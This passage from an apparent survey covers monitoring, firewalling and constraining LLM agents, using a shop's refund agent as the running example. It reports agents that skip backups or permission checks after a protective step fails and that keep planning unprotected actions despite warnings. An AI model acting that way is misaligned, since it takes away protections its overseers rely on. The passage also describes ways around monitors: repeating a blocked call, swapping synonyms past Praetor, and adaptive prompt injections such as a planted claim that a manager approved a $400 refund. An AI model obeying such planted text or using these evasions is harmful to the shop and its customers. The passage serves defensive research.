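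To build the monitor, De Giacomo and colleagues translate each rule into an automaton and label every state with one of the four verdicts. The fraud rule needs only three states: no check yet, checked, and paid without a check. Its automaton retains the record of a check for the rest of the run, whereas the last-activity automaton loses it at the next step.

The logic can also express what should happen after a violation. A compensation rule applies only once another rule is permanently violated. For example, if somebody made a refund outside the gateway without a fraud check, such a rule could require a late check and a report to the manager.

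Checking the order of steps is still not enough. If an agent checks customer 51 for fraud and then refunds customer 52, the run satisfies a rule that a fraud check must come before a refund, even though customer 52 was never checked. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with rules that follow particular values through a run. In its example, software for a self-driving car had to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but the agent validated only the final output. A rule that required only some validation step would not have caught the error.

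On 152 labelled agent runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. About one alarm in ten would have stopped a legitimate action. VIGIL also checks only tool calls. If the agent ran a script that made a payment internally, the payment would not appear in the trace.

### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested what happens when software holds free agents to such rules. Their language combines temporal logic with conditions on arguments and results, such as "every file the agent opens must eventually be closed". The same set of rules can score a finished run or check each call in advance. Rules that require something to happen eventually have to wait until the run ends. Each rule has a weight, and the score is:

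compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules / weight of all rules)

The benchmark has 12 procedures, including loops, branches and lists to work through, at five levels of difficulty. A run needs between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so a model can't rely on what it already knows about the world. Seven models each made 360 runs in three settings:

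- **Baseline:** the agent runs freely, and software scores the result.
- **Block-and-warn:** the software refuses a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged.
- **Soft-block:** the software ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
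| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85. The share of correct answers rose by only about two percentage points. Average compliance under soft-block was 0.75, slightly below the baseline, because a run that ends early can't recover or complete its remaining steps. By these figures, soft-block was the worst setting for three models, although the number given in the paper's text is four.

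Most violations concerned the order of calls, and the agent often answered correctly despite them. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. A shop that checked only whether customers got the right amount would miss these violations.

Neither form of enforcement would be strict enough for a refund. Elkoussy and Perez report that agents rarely repeated a blocked call, but one that did would get its payment through on the second attempt. The payment rule therefore needs a block that repeating the call can't override. The compliance score can also hide a serious violation because it averages across rules. If the fraud rule carried a twentieth of the total weight, a run that broke only that rule would score 0.95.

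The researchers also used the score as a reward to train a small model. Its compliance on the benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. This training makes violations less common, but the shop would still need the gateway for the ones that remain.

### A firewall learned from normal runs

Writing rules requires someone who knows the procedure. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) instead derives the limits from past runs. Its system, Praetor, is a behavioural firewall that refuses any tool call that doesn't resemble the agent's normal behaviour. It targets attacks in which planted text leads an agent through a series of calls that each look harmless.

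Praetor builds an automaton from runs verified as harmless. Each state consists of the latest tool call and up to three calls before it. This is enough to distinguish LPR from LFPR, which the last-activity automaton cannot do. Praetor then drops states with too few recorded transitions (fewer than three by default). In the refund log, this would remove the decline, which occurred only twice, so the firewall would stop the agent from declining anyone.

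Every remaining transition also gets limits on its arguments:

- A number must lie within the range seen in the log, widened by 5% at each end.
- A free text must be close in meaning to the texts in the log.
- A value from a fixed set, or one marked as sensitive, must match a logged value exactly.

Suppose the logged refunds ranged from $20 to $60. Praetor would accept anything from $19 to $63, so it would allow a $60 refund for $40 shoes and refuse a legitimate $80 refund. A range can't replace the rule that the refund must equal the price in the order record.

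Dang tested the firewall with 1,000 attempts for each of five kinds of attack in each scenario. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Scenario | Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| three structured workflows | none | 79.0% |
| three structured workflows | Aegis, which has no model of the call sequence | 12.8% |
| three structured workflows | Praetor | 2.2% |
| travel planning | Praetor | 8.6% |
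| research | Praetor | 12.6% |

The firewall works best where the agent already behaves much like a workflow. Trip planning and research involve more varied sequences, so the automaton has to allow more of them.

It wrongly stopped 2 of 100 harmless runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. For a shop with 1,000 refunds a month, that means 2 to 70 failed requests, with 20 as the best guess. When Dang increased the log from 500 runs to 5,000, the rate of false stops fell to 0.2%.

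The harmless runs and the attacks came from different benchmarks, which may have made them easier to tell apart. In the customer-service scenario, Praetor stopped 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data only because the agent had never used the final tool, so a plain list of permitted tools would have stopped them too. The limits on text are the weakest part. Attackers who swapped words for synonyms got past them 18% of the time. Exact matching for sensitive arguments cut this to 0.4%, provided someone had listed all of those arguments.

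### Why fitness doesn't predict failure

A gateway deals with individual calls, but for reporting, a shop may also want to know which runs are going badly overall. Cho and colleagues tested whether low fitness identifies these runs and found that it did no better than a coin toss, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

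Their automaton can follow nearly every step in both failed and successful runs, so almost all runs have a fitness close to 1. A coding agent that edits a file and runs the tests 40 times without fixing the bug uses only familiar transitions, but repeats them too often.

Cho and colleagues therefore recorded what happened in each state, including the number of visits, the length of the messages and the share of errors. They also measured how surprising each transition was. If a step follows the current state with probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, so rare steps score higher. A classifier trained on these features reached the following AUROC on unseen runs:

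| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom (phone support) | 0.94 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 0.90 |
| ATBench (safe and unsafe runs) | 0.89 |
| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 0.89 |
| SWE-agent (software fixes) | 0.80 |

These features predict failure but don't show whether a run broke a rule. With the raw frequencies in the refund log, the average surprise per step is 0.51 bits for LPFR, 0.75 for LPR and 1.30 for LFPR. LFPR, a legitimate run that checks for fraud earlier, therefore scores higher than LPR, which skips the fraud check. A surprise score would be a poor basis for refusing a payment, but it could help a person decide which runs to look at.

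Predictions during a run are weaker. On the SWE-agent data, a simple monitor for repetitive runs raised its alarm 32% of the way through a run on average. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, only slightly more than the 84.3% of all runs that failed. At about that stage, the features had an AUROC of 0.66. That might justify moving a run to a stronger model or a person sooner, but not ending it.

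### Choosing the right workflow

A compiled workflow prevents forbidden steps only within its own procedure. A person or program must first decide which workflow should handle a request, a step called routing. An exchange request sent to the refund workflow would pass every check and still end in the wrong action.

The two kinds of routing error have very different costs. If the router misses a request that the workflow could have handled, the shop pays for one more agent run. If it wrongly matches an exchange to the refund workflow, the shop may pay out $40. Let p be the probability that a match is right, S the saving from using the workflow and W the cost of a wrong match. Using the workflow is worthwhile only if

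p × S > (1 − p) × W

With a saving of $1 and a loss of $40, the shop breaks even at one wrong match for every 40 right ones. In the alarm task from the first section, where the saving was about $0.0015 a run, one $40 mistake would cancel the savings from about 26,000 correct matches. The calculation favors the free agent by assuming it would have handled the request correctly, but it shows why a router should pass doubtful requests on.

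*PreAct* (Li, 2026) found that a plain comparison of embeddings chose stored programs as well as a language model did. The test repeated the same tasks, though, so it hardly measured how well either method distinguishes similar requests. It would be safer to ask customers whether they want a refund or an exchange before starting a workflow.

### Checking the screen and handing back

PreAct is a system for agents that operate software through the screen. After an agent succeeds at a task, PreAct turns the run into a program in which each state has a test of what the screen shows, such as "the form for a new contact is open". On later runs, the program performs each action only if the test for the current state passes. If a test fails, the agent takes over from the current screen. If all the tests pass, no model is needed to choose the steps. On web tasks, replays ran 8.5 to 13 times faster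 than the agent.

The tests show whether the next action is possible, not whether the task is done. One program for adding a contact filled in the form, pressed "Save" and reached its last step, but no contact existed afterwards. PreAct therefore resets the environment, reruns each new program and stores it only if a separate evaluator confirms the result. Li compared an agent's first attempt at a set of tasks with its second, when it could use the stored programs:

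| Benchmark | Change in solved tasks with the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (15 phone tasks) | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (6 desktop tasks) | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (12 web tasks) | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the check, the agent did worse the second time on all three benchmarks because it reused faulty programs. On WebArena, it did worse even with the check, because the check rejected most programs and this version of PreAct didn't start the full agent when no stored program was available. Once Li added that fallback, the second attempt solved 6.25 tasks on average instead of 2. A compiled workflow can thus make a system less capable than the agent it replaced if the system has no fallback for cases the workflow doesn't cover.

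Two parts of this design are risky for payments. The check before storing a program repeats the task, so checking a refund program would pay the customer again unless it ran on a test copy of the payment system. Handing over to an agent in the middle of a run is also dangerous if the last action may already have taken effect. For example, if the payment call times out, the agent sees no confirmation and may pay a second time. Elkoussy and Perez also note that stopping a procedure halfway can do harm by leaving a system in an inconsistent state.

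### Protections lost during recovery

Handing over to an unconstrained agent also brings back the discretion that the workflow removed. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents recover when a protective step fails, such as the backup before a file change or the permission check before a database query. Seven models worked on 12 kinds of task, and the agents were not told to skip anything.

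Of 249 runs that ended normally after a protective step failed, 41 went on to the sensitive action without the protection, compared with 9 of 247 runs where the failures were random. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs. A log that labels runs by whether the customer got what they asked for would record most of them as successes, and a workflow mined from it could omit the protection.

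Telling the agent about the failed check didn't reliably help. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which an agent kept planning the unprotected action after genuine feedback that the check had failed. Warnings worked better in the AgentLTL benchmark, but there the agent could always satisfy the rule by making the missing call, an option it doesn't have when the fraud service is down.

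The proposed remedy, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the action it protects instead of to a particular sequence of steps. The agent may look for another route, which ARGUS tests in isolation. Immediately before the sensitive action, ARGUS checks again that valid evidence exists for the current data. For a refund, it would accept a check from a second approved fraud service, but not last month's score or a check of another customer.

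In a separate experiment with 864 runs, agents took 97 unprotected actions in the 288 runs without enforcement and none in the 576 runs with it. ARGUS can also help the agent find a permitted alternative. For one model, this raised the share of tasks completed with protections intact by 22 percentage points over blocking alone, but the benefit varied between models.

### Safer exits

Besides refusing a call, the guard described in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) can record an action for audit, ask the user, inspect a script, run it in isolation or quarantine it. On a benchmark of malicious add-ons and files, the guard cut the success rate of attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. On another benchmark, an agent using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed 76% of the harmless tasks under the guard.

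A refusal is also more useful if it includes instructions for continuing. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a separate verifier tracks the workflow and reports the missing steps to the agent. The refund gateway could return a message that customer 52 needs a fraud check, instead of a bare error.

The shop can decide on the exits when it approves the workflow:

| Event | Exit |
|---|---|
| the request fits no workflow | a free agent may read records and draft a reply, but can pay only through the gateway |
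| the fraud service doesn't respond | retry, try another approved service, then pass the request to a person |
| the payment call times out | look up the payment's status before doing anything else |
| the amount differs from the order price | refuse the payment and show a person both figures |
| a refund has gone out without a fraud check | run the check, then report the payment to the manager |

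An employee who takes over needs a record of the steps completed so far, the results of the checks and a list of actions that may have taken effect. Without that list, even a careful employee could repeat a payment that had already gone through, just as the agent could.

Sometimes no permitted route remains, such as when every approved fraud service is down. The request should then stay open and the customer should wait. Ma and colleagues count stopping in such a case as correct behaviour.

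## Concept drift and the upkeep of fixed workflows

An outage at the fraud service is obvious and usually ends within hours. Lasting changes are harder to notice, because a workflow can run without errors long after its procedure is out of date. Concept drift, a change over time in the process that produces the log, also makes process discovery less reliable. Sato, de Freitas and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) that classical algorithms assume all events come from the same version of the process.

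Kraus and van der Aa (2025), in *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes*, distinguish four types:

| Type | What happens | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| sudden | a new version replaces the old one at once | the shop switches every request to a new model overnight |
| gradual | both versions run side by side until the new one takes over | the shop moves a tenth of requests to the new model, then half, then all |
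| incremental | a series of small changes leads to the new version | the shop rewords the agent's instructions every week |
| recurring | versions alternate | customers return unwanted gifts every January |

The right response depends on the type of drift. After a sudden drift, the shop can set aside the older runs and mine the rest. During a gradual drift, the log mixes two procedures, and a miner may combine them into a model that allows parts of both. After a recurring drift, the shop should keep the old version because it will need that version again.

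### Which changes show in the order of steps

Four kinds of change can make an agent's workflow outdated, and their effects on its log differ:

| Cause | Refund example | Effect on the order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| a new model version | the model that classifies complaints starts to count worn soles as damage | each run looks normal, but refunds become more common |
| a changed tool or interface | the order system returns prices in cents instead of dollars | none, although a $40 refund now pays out $4,000 |
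| a changed mix of requests | more customers return shoes after the deadline | declines become more common, although the procedure is still right |
| a changed rule | the shop now requires a photo for every damage claim | none, because the workflow never asks for a photo |

The price error would even pass a rule that the refund must equal the order price, since both figures come from the same field. A fixed limit on the amount would catch it. The missing photo is harder to detect because every run conforms to the approved model, so only someone who knows about the new rule can see that the model is wrong.

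A well-designed workflow can handle some changes. For example, if the branch condition reads the return period from the policy check, the shop can shorten the period from 30 days to 14 without editing the workflow.

The order of steps is more informative for a free agent than for a compiled workflow, because a free agent may rearrange its checks after a model update or ask for the photo after reading the new policy. For a compiled workflow, the shop should also monitor the share of cases on each branch, failed calls, amounts paid, fallbacks and the model's answers where it still makes decisions. Each trace should record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, so that the shop can tell which of them caused a change. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) dealt with this problem by keeping an agent's prompt and tool definitions unchanged during eight days of data collection.

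### Comparing windows of runs

Most drift detectors compare groups of runs from different periods, called windows. The basic method has four steps:

1. Sort the runs by start time and take two consecutive windows.
2. Count a feature in each window, such as how often one activity directly follows another.
3. Use a statistical test to calculate how likely a difference at least this large would be if nothing had changed. This probability is the p-value.
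4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen threshold, then move both windows forward and repeat.

Suppose the refund agent checked fraud first in 60 of 200 runs, the same share as in the original log, and then in 90 of the next 200. Over both windows, it checked fraud first in 150 of 400 runs. With no change, each window should therefore contain about 75 such runs. The expected numbers are in brackets:

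| Window | Fraud check first | Policy check first |
|---|---|---|
| earlier 200 runs | 60 (75) | 140 (125) |
| later 200 runs | 90 (75) | 110 (125) |

The chi-square test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

chi-square = 15²/75 + 15²/125 + 15²/75 + 15²/125 = 9.6

With two windows and two outcomes, this gives a p-value of about 0.002. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one comparison in 500, so the agent's behaviour has very probably changed.

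The shop may not care, since either order of the checks is acceptable. Now suppose the number of refunds without any fraud check rises from 0 in 200 to 2 in 200. The chi-square is 2.0, with a p-value of about 0.16, so the test detects no drift. A rule that requires a fraud check before every payment would catch the first of these runs. Drift detection is useful for changes in behaviour that no rule covers, but it can't replace rules like this one.

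### Delay and false alarms

Larger windows detect a change more reliably but take longer to fill. The table assumes 1,000 refunds a month, an alarm threshold of 0.05 and windows that don't overlap. The detection column gives the chance that a single comparison detects a rise from 30% to 45%.

| Runs per window | Time to fill a window | Chance of detection | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
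| 50 | 1.5 days | 34% | 1 |
| 200 | 6 days | 88% | 0.25 |
| 400 | 12 days | 99% | 0.13 |

Small windows cause more false alarms because they require more comparisons, each with a 5% chance of raising one. The shop could keep windows of 50 and lower the threshold to 0.0125, which would reduce false alarms to one every four months, as with windows of 200. But the chance of detection would fall to about 17%.

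Large windows can also hide short changes. If the agent behaves differently only during a three-day sale, a 12-day window that includes the sale still contains mostly normal runs.

Comparing neighbouring windows can miss gradual drift entirely. If the share of fraud-first runs starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point per window, the first comparison is between 60 of 200 runs and 62 of 200, which gives a chi-square of 0.05. After 15 steps the share has reached 45%, although no single step stood out. Comparing each new window with a fixed window from the time of approval would reveal the change.

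### How well drift detectors work

Bose and colleagues introduced drift detection to process mining in 2011. They compared pairs of activities across fixed-size windows, and a person then looked for low p-values. In *Change Point Detection and Dealing with Gradual and Multi-Order Dynamics*, Martjushev, Bose and van der Aalst made the window size adaptive, with smaller windows around a suspected change and larger ones in stable periods.

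*Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) describes ProDrift, which removes the order between steps that can happen in parallel, then applies a chi-square test to whole runs. LPFR and LFPR therefore count as the same run, so ProDrift would not detect the rise in fraud-first runs. This is a fault only if the order matters to the shop. *A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes* (Gallego-Fontenla, Vidal and Lama, 2019) combines process discovery with conformance checking to find sudden changes, and tests the combination on 68 synthetic logs.

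Such results were hard to compare, because Sato and colleagues found no common datasets, metrics or test procedure. Adams, Pitsch and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection*, therefore ran eight detectors on the same 90 synthetic logs, which contained only sudden drifts. A detection counted as correct if it fell within about 200 runs of the true change. These are the results for four of the detectors:

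| Detector | What it compares | F1 score | Average distance from the true change | Average share detected per type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINV | which activities follow which in each run | 0.86 | 54 runs | 85% |
| EMD | how often each complete sequence occurs | 0.83 | 44 runs | 88% |
| LCDD | which pairs of neighbouring steps occur | 0.67 | 26 runs | 71% |
| ProDrift | how often each run occurs, ignoring the order of parallel steps | 0.60 | 18 runs | 39% |

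No detector was best on every measure. ProDrift located changes most precisely but missed many of them. RINV and LCDD record whether one step follows another but not how often, so they are poor at detecting changes in frequency, such as the one in the refund example. The scores also overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because Adams and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each measure. An analyst can't do this with a real log, because the true changes are unknown.

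Kraus and van der Aa's newer detector turns a log into an image by dividing the runs into 200 windows, counting the pairs of neighbouring steps in each and calculating how similar every window is to every other. A neural network for recognising objects in pictures then detects the patterns that drifts leave in the image. When a detection could be off by 5% of the log's length, the detector's F1 score for locating changes in 7,500 test logs was 0.83, against 0.64 for the best older method. With errors in 30% of the runs, its score was 0.82, while ProDrift's fell from 0.67 to almost zero.

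The detector flagged none of the logs without drift, but about 9% of the logs it classified as stable did contain drift. Kraus and van der Aa describe this 9% as false alarms, which contradicts the perfect recall for stable logs in their results. The test logs came from the same generator as the 40,000 training logs, which favours their method. On a separate set of 115 logs from other sources, the detector still scored 0.92, against 0.79 for the best rival method. All methods had their settings tuned on that set. The detector analyses a complete log, so it suits periodic review better than immediate alarms.

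Real logs rarely come with a record of the actual process changes. Kraus and van der Aa's detector found one sudden drift in a hospital's log where an older tool had found two, and nobody knows which is right. *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021) reports clearer evidence from five related logs. In each log, its method found that old behaviour disappeared at the end of 2017 and new behaviour appeared at the beginning of 2018. Before the change, employees could send a submitted document to either a "pre-approver" or a supervisor.

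Recent work covers live event streams, where many cases are unfinished. *AVOCADO* (2025), a challenge for methods that keep updating a process model, points out that no fixed model can serve as the correct answer while the process is changing. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) adjusts the number of events in each window to the complexity of the process. The average window grew from 9.3 events to 13.3 as a simulated process gradually became more complex. These tests show which methods are worth trying on agents, but none used agent logs, so they don't establish how well the methods will work there.

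### What four models on the same tasks show

Replacing the model is a common cause of drift for agents, but one experiment suggests it may matter less than expected. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench includes runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. For each of three domains, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from all four models' runs, and it replayed every model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as further evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape behaviour more than the model does. If so, a workflow could often keep its structure when the model changes.

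But the result follows largely from how the automaton is built. It keeps almost every pair of consecutive steps from any model's runs, so it can replay nearly all the runs, however much the models differ.

Such a score can mean little. Suppose a new model in the refund agent never checks for fraud and handles every request as LPR. Its fitness would be 1.000 because the automaton mined from the original ten runs accepts LPR, even though none of those runs came from the new model.

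Other measurements do show differences between models. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers to predict failed runs from one model's behaviour. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.877 on the same model and 0.786 on the others, so the signs of failure only partly transfer between models. Deng found that larger models checked their work more often in 2,000 public runs of coding agents. Models can thus use the same transitions at different frequencies, which replay fitness does not measure. The four models in the replay test all date from early 2025, so the test provides little evidence about switching to a much newer one.

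A more useful test is to run the old and new models on the same stored requests and compare their calls, arguments and answers. In a workflow, only the decisions still left to the model need this comparison. If the two models classify 300 damage claims and disagree on nine, a person can read all nine before the switch.

### When a workflow hides better procedures

A successful workflow also keeps the log from recording alternatives that could improve it. Once software handles every ordinary refund, the log contains only the sequences that the workflow allows. Fitness is therefore always perfect, and mining the log again can only return the same workflow or part of it.

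The change was visible in the document-approval logs because people started to work differently. Software would have kept using the old route until somebody rewrote it. Similarly, if the payment provider introduces instant store credit that many customers would prefer, an agent with discretion might discover and offer it. The workflow would keep making card refunds, and its log would contain no sign of an alternative.

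Malik argues that discovery never stops in Microsoft's network system because agents not bound to a workflow handle every new kind of incident. This can uncover solutions to new problems, but not better solutions to familiar ones. Cases that leave the workflow through a fallback don't uncover those either, since they are unusual by definition.

The shop can keep looking for better routes by sending a random sample of ordinary cases to an agent that chooses its own steps. For the alarm task in AppWorld, sending 2% of requests to the agent would nearly double the average cost, but the average would still be about one twenty-fourth of the agent's cost. With 1,000 refunds a month, 2% gives 20 agent runs. The shop then has an 88% chance of seeing a better route within a month if the agent finds it in one run out of ten, and an 18% chance if the agent finds it in one run out of a hundred.

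The sample should be random, because an agent that gets only the easy or difficult cases can't be compared fairly with the workflow. The payment rules must still apply to these cases. A safer option is a shadow run, in which the workflow handles the real request while the agent works on a copy that can't move money. If the agent reads the current policy and asks for a photo that the workflow doesn't request, a person can check whether the rule has changed. But a shadow run can't show how the customer would have responded to a different offer.

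### Expiry dates and regression tests

Some changes produce no signal, so approvals should also expire. A payment workflow might need a new review every six months, and immediately after any change to its model, tools or policy. The shop should schedule each review to finish before the approval expires. Otherwise, the workflow will either run without a valid approval or leave employees to handle a thousand refunds a month that they hadn't planned for.

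Regression tests can run much more often. They repeat stored cases after every change and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, a test could confirm that the workflow still refuses a refund after a high fraud score. But such tests have two blind spots:

- **Old tool replies:** if a test uses recorded replies from the order system, it will still pass after the real system switches to cents. Some tests must call the current interface, with payments going to a test account.
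- **Old rules:** if the shop shortens the return period to 14 days, a test that expects a refund on day 20 will reject the correct workflow. The person responsible for the policy therefore has to update the tests too.

### A firmware update and the earlier approval

Malik reports a case in which a fully deterministic workflow broke because a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and the code that read the output failed. The system automatically demoted the workflow to a hybrid, in which a language model interpreted the new format. After a series of clean runs, the system promoted it back to deterministic execution. Malik presents this as adaptation "without a human deciding when to switch".

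The failure was easy to detect because the code stopped working. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have read the wrong one without raising an error. Malik's system demotes a workflow after a failed execution, a safety violation or a failed acceptance test, so it would have missed the swap unless a test or safety rule covered it.

The demotion also brought in a model to interpret the output. The human review that Malik's criteria require before the final promotion covered code that reads the output in a fixed way, not a model's interpretation of a new format. Code still chooses the action in a hybrid, but a wrong interpretation can lead it to choose the wrong one. If the refund workflow's code failed to read a new payment reply, a model might confuse the order total with the amount still refundable, and the code would then pay the wrong sum.

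The shop could approve a hybrid version in advance as a standby, with its own tests and a lower payment limit. Without that approval, the demoted workflow should be able to read records and prepare a refund, but a person should approve the payment. The software can then respond to the failure immediately without giving a model authority that nobody has granted it.

Promotion back to deterministic execution requires new code to read the new format, even if the diagram is unchanged. The clean hybrid runs show that the model could interpret the output, but not that the new code can. Malik's criteria call for human review at this step, but the account of the incident does not mention whether anyone reviewed the code or how many clean runs preceded the promotion.

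How much of the workflow needs a new review depends on what changed:

| Change | New approval needed |
|---|---|
| new code reads the same fields from a different format | an engineer checks the code and tests it on current replies |
| a model temporarily reads the fields | an engineer checks the model's answers, and the returns manager sets a payment limit |
| a new model version answers an existing question | the returns manager judges the cases where the old and new versions disagree |
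| a rule or branch condition changes | the returns manager approves the rule, and an engineer checks the code |

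## How much safety comes from less model freedom

Mining, reviewing and maintaining a workflow takes a lot of work. For safety, the effort pays off only if the workflow does less harm than the agent it replaces. Its advocates claim several separate benefits, and each leaves a gap:

| Claimed benefit | Refund example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| fewer reachable actions | the workflow can't pay before the fraud check | it pays the wrong amount |
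| repeatable behaviour | identical claims get identical answers | every answer is wrong in the same way |
| checks before execution | an engineer can test a request on day 31 before launch | nobody thinks of testing day 31 |
| less exposure to instructions hidden in data | text in a complaint can't add a step | the text misleads a model that classifies the complaint |
| clearer audit | the code shows which condition led to a payment | the condition implements the wrong rule |

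### Malik's argument for rising safety

Malik argues that safety holds steady or improves each time a procedure moves from a free agent to a hybrid, and from a hybrid to fixed code. The argument, which Malik calls safety monotonicity, compares four properties:

| Property | Free agent | Hybrid | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditability | full trace | full trace | full trace |
| reproducibility | about 50% | about 90% | 100% |
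| control of damage | a person approves changes | software checks the form of each action | people can verify the logic in advance |
| compliance | depends on a person being present | built in | built in |

No property gets worse from left to right. The system promotes only procedures that agents have already carried out reliably, and it demotes them if they fail. A free agent with the same tools could produce any run that the workflow can, so the workflow's worst possible run is no worse than the agent's.

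But the worst case doesn't determine how often harm occurs. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 monthly refund requests arrive on day 31 or 32, just after the return period ends. An agent that applies the policy correctly 95% of the time wrongly pays about one of them. A 100% reproducible workflow with the mined limit of 32.5 days wrongly pays all 20 every month.

Repetition also changes how errors are distributed. If an agent gets each refund wrong with an independent probability of 1%, it makes about ten errors in 1,000 refunds and almost never more than 20. If a workflow instead has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every refund wrong, the expected number of errors is still ten, but the shop will have either none or 1,000. If somebody notices the fault and stops the workflow after 50 refunds, the expected number falls to 0.5. Repeatable behaviour therefore helps most when people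 would notice the repeated error, such as refunds that are too small, which customers soon complain about. It helps less when refunds are too large, because few customers report them.

The comparison of damage control has a similar weakness, because a person who approves each change looks at it, whereas people can verify fixed logic but may not have done so. Malik acknowledges that the system may promote a procedure too early if it has seen too few variations, and relies on demotion and human review to catch this. The argument shows that reproducibility rises, which is almost true by definition, but not that harm falls.

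### Counting the refund agent's options

The inductive miner's model allows four of the refund agent's 625 possible four-step sequences. The reduction is larger for an agent that may make up to ten calls, because it has about 12.2 million possible sequences.

These counts give every sequence equal weight, but the agent used only three in its ten runs, with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. Entropy gives a fairer comparison because it accounts for these frequencies. It is log₂ 625, or 9.3 bits, for 625 equally likely sequences, 2 bits for four, and only 1.5 bits for the agent's observed choices. The agent's behavior therefore already varied less than the model allows, so the model's limits matter mainly when something disrupts that behavior, such as a failed tool or a planted instruction.

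The count also leaves out the arguments. If the payment tool accepts any amount up to $500 and any of 2,000 customers, the single step "refund" covers 100 million different payments. The table shows the most that the shop could lose on one request about a $40 pair of shoes if the agent makes four calls:

| | Agent chooses the amount | Software copies the amount from the order |
|---|---|---|
| agent chooses the steps | $2,000 | $160 |
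| workflow fixes the steps | $500 | $40 |

Here, fixing the amount limits the loss more than fixing the steps does. If the payment tool also refused a second refund for the same order, the $160 would fall to $40 without any workflow. Some of the safety people attribute to workflows therefore comes from limits a shop could also place on an agent that chooses its own steps. Those limits would not make the agent check for fraud, though.

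The payee needs the same treatment. Qin and colleagues call it "authority confusion" when an agent treats content an attacker influenced as enough reason to act. A valid email address can appear in a relevant document without being a recipient the user approved. Tracking sources helps, but *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) points out that systems that track sources verify where a value came from, not whether it is correct. A price from the order record would pass such a check even if the record were wrong.

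### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a customer's complaint might include the sentence "The manager has approved a refund of $400." A free agent reads the complaint and chooses its next tool call in the same context, so the sentence can directly influence that choice.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. In one of them, plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send an email to the boss's address. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add a call or change the recipient, but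 it can change the body of the email. In a more general pattern, code-then-execute, the model writes a program instead of a list.

Neither pattern protects against instructions in the request itself, because the model bases its plan on the request. But a mined workflow's steps exist before any customer writes in, so the customer's message can be treated as data too.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) implements code-then-execute. One model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. The surrounding software tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may affect which existing branch the program takes, but it can't create a new one. In a shoe-refund workflow,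 a planted sentence couldn't add a second payment, but it could cause a model to misclassify the shoes as damaged on arrival, which would select the refund branch.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and nine other defences against attacks that adapt. Another model rewrote the planted text over six rounds, guided by which versions had worked. These are the results with no defence and with CaMeL:

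| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 26.3% | 52.4% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% → 52.6% | 8.7% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% → 28.1% | 34.7% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% → 38.6% | 16.5% → 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 40.4% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented the agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The trade-off was worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task completion rate fell by 30 percentage points while the attack success rate fell by 1.3 points. The security benefit of a fixed plan depends heavily on how easily the agent could be fooled without one.

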